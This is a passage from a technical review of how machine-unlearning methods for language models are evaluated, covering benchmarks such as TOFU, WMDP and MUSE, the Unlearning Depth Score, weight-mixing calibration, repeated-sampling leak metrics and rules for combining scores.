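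This affects utility metrics as well. Thaker and colleagues point out that if retain-set questions depend on the forgotten material, successful unlearning should lower the retain score. WMDP's retain questions include college biology and virology, so a method that loses a few points on virology may have damaged the model or may have worked as intended. On TOFU, comparing the unlearned model with the retain model would show which had happened.

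The biggest difference is in the outcome that matters, which is what someone could do with the model's help. Bogen and colleagues stress that a model's outputs are not the same as what people do with them, and that harmless-looking answers can serve harmful ends. Average accuracy on a set of questions may not even rank models correctly by how much they would help. In this made-up example, a user needs the model's help with three steps, and succeeds at each with a probability equal to the model's accuracy on that topic:

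| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average accuracy | Chance of completing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

Model A has the better unlearning score, but model B is less useful to the attacker because it fails at a step the attacker can't skip.

A direct test of criterion validity would give some novices the original model and others an unlearned one, then compare how well each group does on a harmless task that requires similar skills. Che and colleagues came closer to such a test by checking their WMDP results against the UK AI Security Institute's own biology evaluation, but that evaluation also measures the model rather than what a user can do with it.

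Negative findings about metrics on TOFU should carry over to other settings better than positive ones. A metric that misses knowledge even on TOFU, where the wording of every fact is known, is unlikely to do better on facts that appear in hundreds of versions in a model's training data. But a metric that works on TOFU may depend on that known wording.

### What a crude proxy can rule out

Someone who accepts most of this can still use simple metrics to detect failure, though not to measure its extent. If a model recites a deleted biography word for word in answer to an ordinary question, it has failed at suppression and almost certainly at removal. Feng and colleagues recommend treating a positive result on a memorization test as strong evidence that the information is present, and a negative result as inconclusive. Thaker and colleagues similarly test models only with non-adversarial questions,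 because a method that fails those doesn't need a harder test.

Some assumed numbers show how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose that 20% of checkpoints are adequately unlearned, that 95% of those pass a simple test, and that half of the inadequate ones pass too. Then

$$P(\text{adequate} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.02$$

$$P(\text{adequate} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.32$$

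A failure nearly settles the question, while a pass only raises the probability from 20% to 32%.

A crude measure can also lead to a better one. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, which people first judged by touch. They accepted the thermometer partly because it agreed with touch, and later trusted it more than touch because its readings were more consistent and fitted a theory of heat.

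The reply works only if adequate models rarely fail, and that depends on where the evaluator sets the cut-off. On the MUSE news task, a cut-off near zero would reject the retain model, which scores 33.1. Nobody knows the equivalent score for WMDP, where a model at 60% has clearly failed but one at 32% may not have.

A one-sided test also doesn't rank the methods that pass it. It could justify dropping IdkNLL, which caused almost no forgetting on TOFU, but not picking SimNPO, AltPO or NPO as the best.

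## Metric suites proposed in response

A developer choosing among SimNPO, AltPO and NPO needs sensitive metrics, which correctly order models that have lost different shares of the knowledge. The metrics should also be faithful (separating models that know the facts from models that don't) and robust (giving the same result after an attack). Sensitivity matters most for ranking, but researchers have tested it least. Some recent proposals introduce new measurements, and others change how evaluators combine existing ones.

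### How the Unlearning Depth Score works

The Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) came first among the 20 metrics that Lee, Kim and Jo compared. It uses activation patching, which runs two models on the same text, copies one model's internal state at some layer into the other, and lets the second model finish the computation. If the second model still produces the fact that was meant to be unlearned, the copied state contained enough information to recover it. In UDS, the second model is always the original model, which can decode the fact.

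Lee, Kim and Jo first had GPT-5.2 split each TOFU answer into an opening and the fact itself. In one answer, the opening ends with "predominantly writes in the genre of" and the fact is "historical fiction". Every model receives the question and the correct opening, and only the $T$ tokens of the fact, $y_1$ to $y_T$, count towards the score. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Run the original model and record the probability $p(y_t)$ that it assigns to each token of the fact.
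2. Copy the retain model's state at layer $l$ into the original model, and measure how far the log-probability of the fact drops. Do this for every layer.
3. Repeat step 2 with the unlearned model's states.
4. At each layer that carries the fact, divide the drop from step 3 by the drop from step 2, and average these ratios.

If $p^{R,l}$ is the probability after copying in the retain model's state, the drop in step 2 is

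$$\Delta^R_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p(y_t) - \log p^{R,l}(y_t)\right]$$

and $\Delta^U_l$ is the same quantity for the unlearned model. A layer counts as carrying the fact if $\Delta^R_l$ is above 0.05. The erasure ratio at that layer, limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the score for the question are

$$e_l = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta^U_l}{\Delta^R_l},\, 0,\, 1\right), \qquad \text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^R_l\, e_l}{\sum_l \Delta^R_l}$$

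A score of 0 means the fact is as easy to recover from the unlearned model's states as from the original's, and 1 means it is no easier to recover than from the retain model's. The overall score is the average over the 400 questions, excluding six that have no layer above the threshold.

### One fact, layer by layer

The paper compares UDS with logit lens on the example "historical fiction", using a model unlearned with IdkDPO. Logit lens skips the layers between each state and the output layer. The table shows the odd-numbered layers from 7 to 15, the last layer.

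| Layer | Drop with retain model's state | Drop with unlearned model's state | Erasure ratio, UDS | Erasure ratio, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

In the two UDS columns, the retain model's drops add up to 4.249 and the unlearned model's to 0.862, with the negative value counted as zero. These layers alone give a UDS of 0.862/4.249 = 0.20, and including the even-numbered layers raises it to 0.209. Logit lens gives 0.801, which indicates that the model has lost most of the fact, while UDS indicates that the fact is still largely recoverable.

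The two metrics differ because unlearning shifted the middle layers' states into a form that the output layer can't decode directly, but that the original model's later layers can still convert into the right answer. At layer 15 no later layers remain, so both metrics give the same ratio.

This example is good evidence for preferring UDS to logit lens, but it doesn't show that ordinary output metrics would have missed the fact. At layer 15, the unlearned model's state reduces the fact's per-token probability to $e^{-0.436}$, or 65% of its original value, while the retain model's state reduces it to 18%. Answer probability, measured on this fact alone, would probably have detected the remaining knowledge too.

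UDS can also show which facts a method fails to remove. One IdkNLL model scored 0.624 on yes/no questions and below 0.05 on names, book titles and every other type of question. Its overall score was 0.076, and almost half of that came from the yes/no questions, which were only 21 of the 361 in this breakdown. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" works as a denial of a yes/no answer but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name.

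### How well UDS meets the three demands

The evidence for sensitivity is stronger for UDS than for its rivals, because UDS closely tracked the share of the forget set that partly trained models had not seen. UDS also scored highest on faithfulness. A cut-off of 0.77 best separated models that had trained on the facts from models that hadn't. Among the checkpoints representing the eight methods in the paper's ranking, only those of UNDIAL (0.871) and AltPO (0.816) score above that cut-off.

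The evidence on robustness is less complete. Lee, Kim and Jo propose that a stable UDS could let developers avoid retesting every model after quantization and relearning. But they also report that one epoch of relearning restores a model's ability to generate the answers without much changing the knowledge that UDS measures. A developer worried about the generated answers would still have to run the relearning attack.

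The paper also gives a version for cases without a retain model. This version skips step 2 and averages the drops $\Delta^U_l$ over all layers and questions. Over the 150 checkpoints, its ranking correlates at 0.994 with that of the full UDS, and 96.7% of the checkpoints move by no more than ten places. The agreement is strong, but the checkpoints range from nearly intact to fully erased, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. A move of ten places could also reorder the best few checkpoints.

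Without the retain model, the score has no upper limit, so a badly damaged model could cause enormous drops and rank first. The full version limits this problem by capping each ratio at 1, but the cap also prevents it from detecting over-unlearning, so Lee, Kim and Jo recommend checking utility alongside UDS. They tested UDS only on TOFU, which has short factual answers, and don't know how it would extend to long texts or multi-step reasoning.

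Adding UDS to a suite doesn't make the suite more consistent. Across the eight methods in the paper's ranking, UDS and the membership inference score have a rank correlation of only 0.24, even though both use the retain model as their reference.

### Equalizing utility before comparing forgetting

Rankings depend on how the evaluator weighs forgetting against utility. Wang and colleagues try to avoid the choice by making utility equal first. They mix the weights of the original and unlearned models:

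$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the mixed model is the original model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the unlearned one. For each method, they look for the largest $\alpha$ that keeps extraction strength on the retain data above a set share of its original value, 95% for Phi-1.5 and 90% for Llama-2-7B. They then rank the mixed models by extraction strength on the forget set, where lower is better. Extraction strength changes fairly smoothly with $\alpha$, so a binary search can find this value without retraining.

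The table shows the effect on Llama-2-7B for TOFU's 5% task. KL is the method called KL Min in GEMMU.

| Method | Retain set, unmixed | Forget set, unmixed | Retain set, mixed | Forget set, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The original model scores 0.83 on the retain set and 0.77 on the forget set. Before mixing, gradient ascent appears to forget perfectly because it has destroyed the model. Mixing restores most of the model's ability, but also nearly all of its forget-set knowledge. Ranking methods after mixing is therefore better than ranking them by forgetting alone, since a collapsed model can no longer rank first.

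The calibration also improves the standing of some older methods. GradDiff has the lowest forget-set score on Llama for the 1% and 10% tasks, and KL has the lowest for the 5% task. Wang and colleagues conclude that variants of gradient ascent remain promising if researchers tune them well.

### What calibration leaves unsettled

The mixed models differ slightly in utility. On the 5% task with Llama, the six methods' retain scores range from 86% to 94% of the original, and four methods fall below the 90% minimum. This may be because the search procedure, as printed, returns the last $\alpha$ it tried even if that mixture failed the test.

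The ranking also depends on the settings chosen for each method. Wang and colleagues picked one weight for the retain term, $\lambda$, for each method and used it for both models and all three forget-set sizes. Their tuning results show what would have happened if they had chosen it separately for the 5% task on Llama:

| Method | Forget score with the shared $\lambda$ | Best forget score for this task |
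|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| NPO | 0.110 | 0.044 |
| GradDiff | 0.339 | 0.090 |

KL would drop from first to third among these methods, and NPO would rank first. The strictness of the calibration matters less. On the 5% task, Wang and colleagues varied the required share of retained ability and found the same ranking each time.

Calibration also does not make rankings consistent across base models. The rankings of the six methods on Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B have a Spearman correlation of 0.26 on the 1% task, 0.14 on the 5% task and 0.37 on the 10% task. With six methods, none of these correlations is distinguishable from chance.

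Dorna and colleagues object that the procedure relies on extraction strength to measure both forgetting and utility. It has no privacy score to penalize over-unlearning, and it doesn't check whether the model still writes fluently when asked about the forget set. They also say that it doesn't specify which metrics researchers may use to select checkpoints, and acknowledge that their own benchmark has the same limitations to a lesser degree.

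The objection about utility seems the strongest. A mixed model can still answer questions about TOFU's other authors but be worse at mathematics or following instructions, as Fan and colleagues found with open-ended tests. The objection about over-unlearning is weaker, because mixing moves an over-unlearned model back towards the original. Mixing doesn't remove the problem, though, since the final comparison still ranks the lowest forget score best, even if it is below the retain model's.

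Extraction strength was among the more faithful metrics in both text studies, and it responds smoothly to $\alpha$, which suggests that it is sensitive to partial unlearning. This is weaker evidence than the test of UDS on partly trained models, because nobody knows exactly how much knowledge a mixed model has. Calibrated models may also be unusually likely to recover knowledge when quantized, because mixing multiplies every weight change by $\alpha$ and quantization most easily undoes small changes. Wang and colleagues did not include quantization among the attacks they tried.

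### Repeated sampling and core tokens

Most output metrics score the single answer that a model gives when it always picks the most probable token. *Leak@k* (2025) instead proposes measuring how likely the forgotten knowledge is to reappear when the model generates $k$ answers at random. If each answer has an independent probability $q$ of revealing the fact, the probability that at least one does is

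$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

A 1% risk of a leak per answer becomes a 47% risk of at least one leak over 64 answers, and a 5% risk becomes 96%. On MUSE's news task, models that seemed to have forgotten a passage reproduced it word for word in the worst of 64 samples.

The paper used a temperature of 0.2, which makes sampling strongly favour the most probable tokens. Suppose a harmless token has a probability of 0.5 at the start of an answer and a revealing one has 0.3. Ordinary greedy decoding never picks the revealing token. At this temperature, ignoring other tokens, sampling picks it with probability $0.3^5/(0.3^5 + 0.5^5)$, or about 7%, so it will almost certainly appear in at least one of 64 attempts.

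Sampling repeatedly makes the metric better at detecting suppressed knowledge, but it can reduce faithfulness. A retain model that guesses at random on a yes/no question will also give the right answer at least once in 64 attempts. A fair comparison has to sample from the retain model equally often, or use only facts that are very hard to guess.

*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes DCUE, a metric based on an answer's core tokens. DCUE uses a validation set to correct biases in the model's confidence on these tokens, then compares the resulting distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Like UDS, it is meant to exclude stock phrasing that any model could predict.

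The invented biography used earlier to compare metrics shows why this could help. Over the whole sentence, the average token probability was 0.73 for the mildly unlearned model and 0.40 for the retain model. On "Lisbon" alone, the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.01, a much larger relative difference. However, the retain model can infer "Portuguese" from "Lisbon", so counting "Portuguese" as a core token would make the two models somewhat harder to tell apart.

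### Averages, gates and worst-case rules

A suite of good metrics still needs a rule for combining them. ULTRA, which Arslan and Aydemir proposed in 2026 as a standardized certificate of unlearning, uses a worst-case rule. As Khan and colleagues describe it, ULTRA sets requirements for a model's behaviour, its resistance to membership inference, its internal representations and its consistency on the retain set. Worst-case aggregation means that the weakest result determines the outcome. In its simplest form, for scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, the overall score is

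$$S = \min(s_1, \ldots, s_n)$$

A gate instead sets a minimum for each score and rejects any model that misses one, and the evaluator then ranks the remaining models by some other criterion. In this made-up example, higher is better on every score:

| Checkpoint | Behaviour | Membership | Representation | Retain set | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
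| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

A has the highest average, and B wins under the worst-case rule. If every score must reach 0.5 and the models that pass are ranked by behaviour score, A is eliminated and C wins. Raising the threshold to 0.6 also eliminates C, leaving only B. A harmonic mean puts C first with 0.74, ahead of B with 0.70 and A with 0.61. Like the harmonic mean, K-Bench's score, which multiplies its three components, makes a very low result hard to offset.

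The worst-case rule suits a certificate, because a leak through any one route is enough to fail a model. It is less suitable for ranking, partly because the score depends on the number of metrics. Suppose a model's true score is 0.70 on every metric and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected minimum is 0.65 with four metrics and 0.61 with 20, so a larger suite gives the same model a lower score on average.

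The rule also assumes that the scores share a scale. In the TOFU comparison by Dorna and colleagues, RMU has the highest minimum of memorization, privacy and utility, at 0.47. SimNPO follows with 0.32, and the retain model would come third, because its memorization score is only 0.31. Suppose that we replace each memorization score $M$ with its closeness to the retain model's score $M_r$, using the formula that Lee, Kim and Jo apply to membership inference:

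$$1 - \min\left(\frac{|M - M_r|}{M_r},\, 1\right)$$

The retain model's minimum then rises to 0.99, and SimNPO has the highest score of the eight methods, at 0.63. A worst-case rule therefore still requires a choice between less knowledge and closeness to the retain model.

Averaging over questions can also hide failures. If a model recites 10 of 400 deleted answers in full and reveals nothing of the others, its average extraction strength is 0.025, which looks excellent even though the model still exposes the people described in those 10 answers. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* criticizes existing evaluations for emphasizing average privacy leakage, and proposes an attack, RULI, that measures both privacy and the success of unlearning.

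Khan and colleagues use gates differently. They apply three validity checks to the experiment before anyone interprets a score, and they keep the scores separate afterwards. Keeping them separate prevents a single number from hiding a conflict, but it doesn't identify the best method when the scores disagree. The same researchers also take the opposite approach in *Metric Unreliability in Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026), which proposes a single unified score.

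### Hazardous knowledge, cost and independent tests

Few of these proposals have been tested on hazardous knowledge. The table lists what each one requires besides the unlearned model, and which benchmarks its developers tested it on.

| Proposal | Requirements | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| UDS | Original model's weights, short factual answers, a retain model for the full version | TOFU |
| Calibration by mixing | Original model's weights, reference answers | TOFU |
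| Leak@k | Many sampled answers per question | TOFU, MUSE, WMDP |
| Dorna and colleagues' suite for ranking methods | Reference answers, unseen comparison texts, a retain model | TOFU |

*Leak@k* reports that leakage persisted across methods on all three of its benchmarks, so repeated sampling can already be used to test the unlearning of hazardous knowledge. The open-answer tests that Fan and colleagues ran on WMDP questions can also be used for this now.

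UDS might work on WMDP without a retain model, using the text of the correct option as the fact. But a drop in probability would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how large it would be for a model that never learned the material.

Calibration should be easier to transfer. An evaluator could mix the original weights back into each unlearned model until every method had the same MMLU accuracy, and then compare accuracy on WMDP. This would be most useful when one method forgets more and another preserves more. It would probably not change RMU's lead in the original WMDP paper, where RMU beat three earlier methods on both scores, because mixing the original weights back into those three models would normally raise their accuracy on hazardous questions further.

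Most of these metrics require little compute, but a retain model for knowledge learned in pretraining would require a prohibitive amount. On one RTX A6000 graphics card, UDS took 19 seconds for a 1B model and 184 seconds for an 8B model, while the group of memorization metrics took 28 and 106 seconds. Calibration requires one evaluation on the retain data for each step of the search. Repeated sampling takes longer. Lee, Kim and Jo's three ROUGE metrics took 160 seconds in total at 8B, so sampling 64 answers per question for just one of them would take about an hour at that speed.

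Independent testing is also scarce. Two other teams have repeated the meta-evaluation behind Dorna and colleagues' choice of metrics, with mixed results. Dorna and colleagues confirmed that extraction strength is a relatively reliable metric, but they criticized calibration by argument alone, without rerunning the procedure. The evidence for UDS comes from its developers, Lee, Kim and Jo. They have released their code, and MUSE already has retain models, so another team could test UDS on news articles and books before anyone relies on it for hazardous knowledge.
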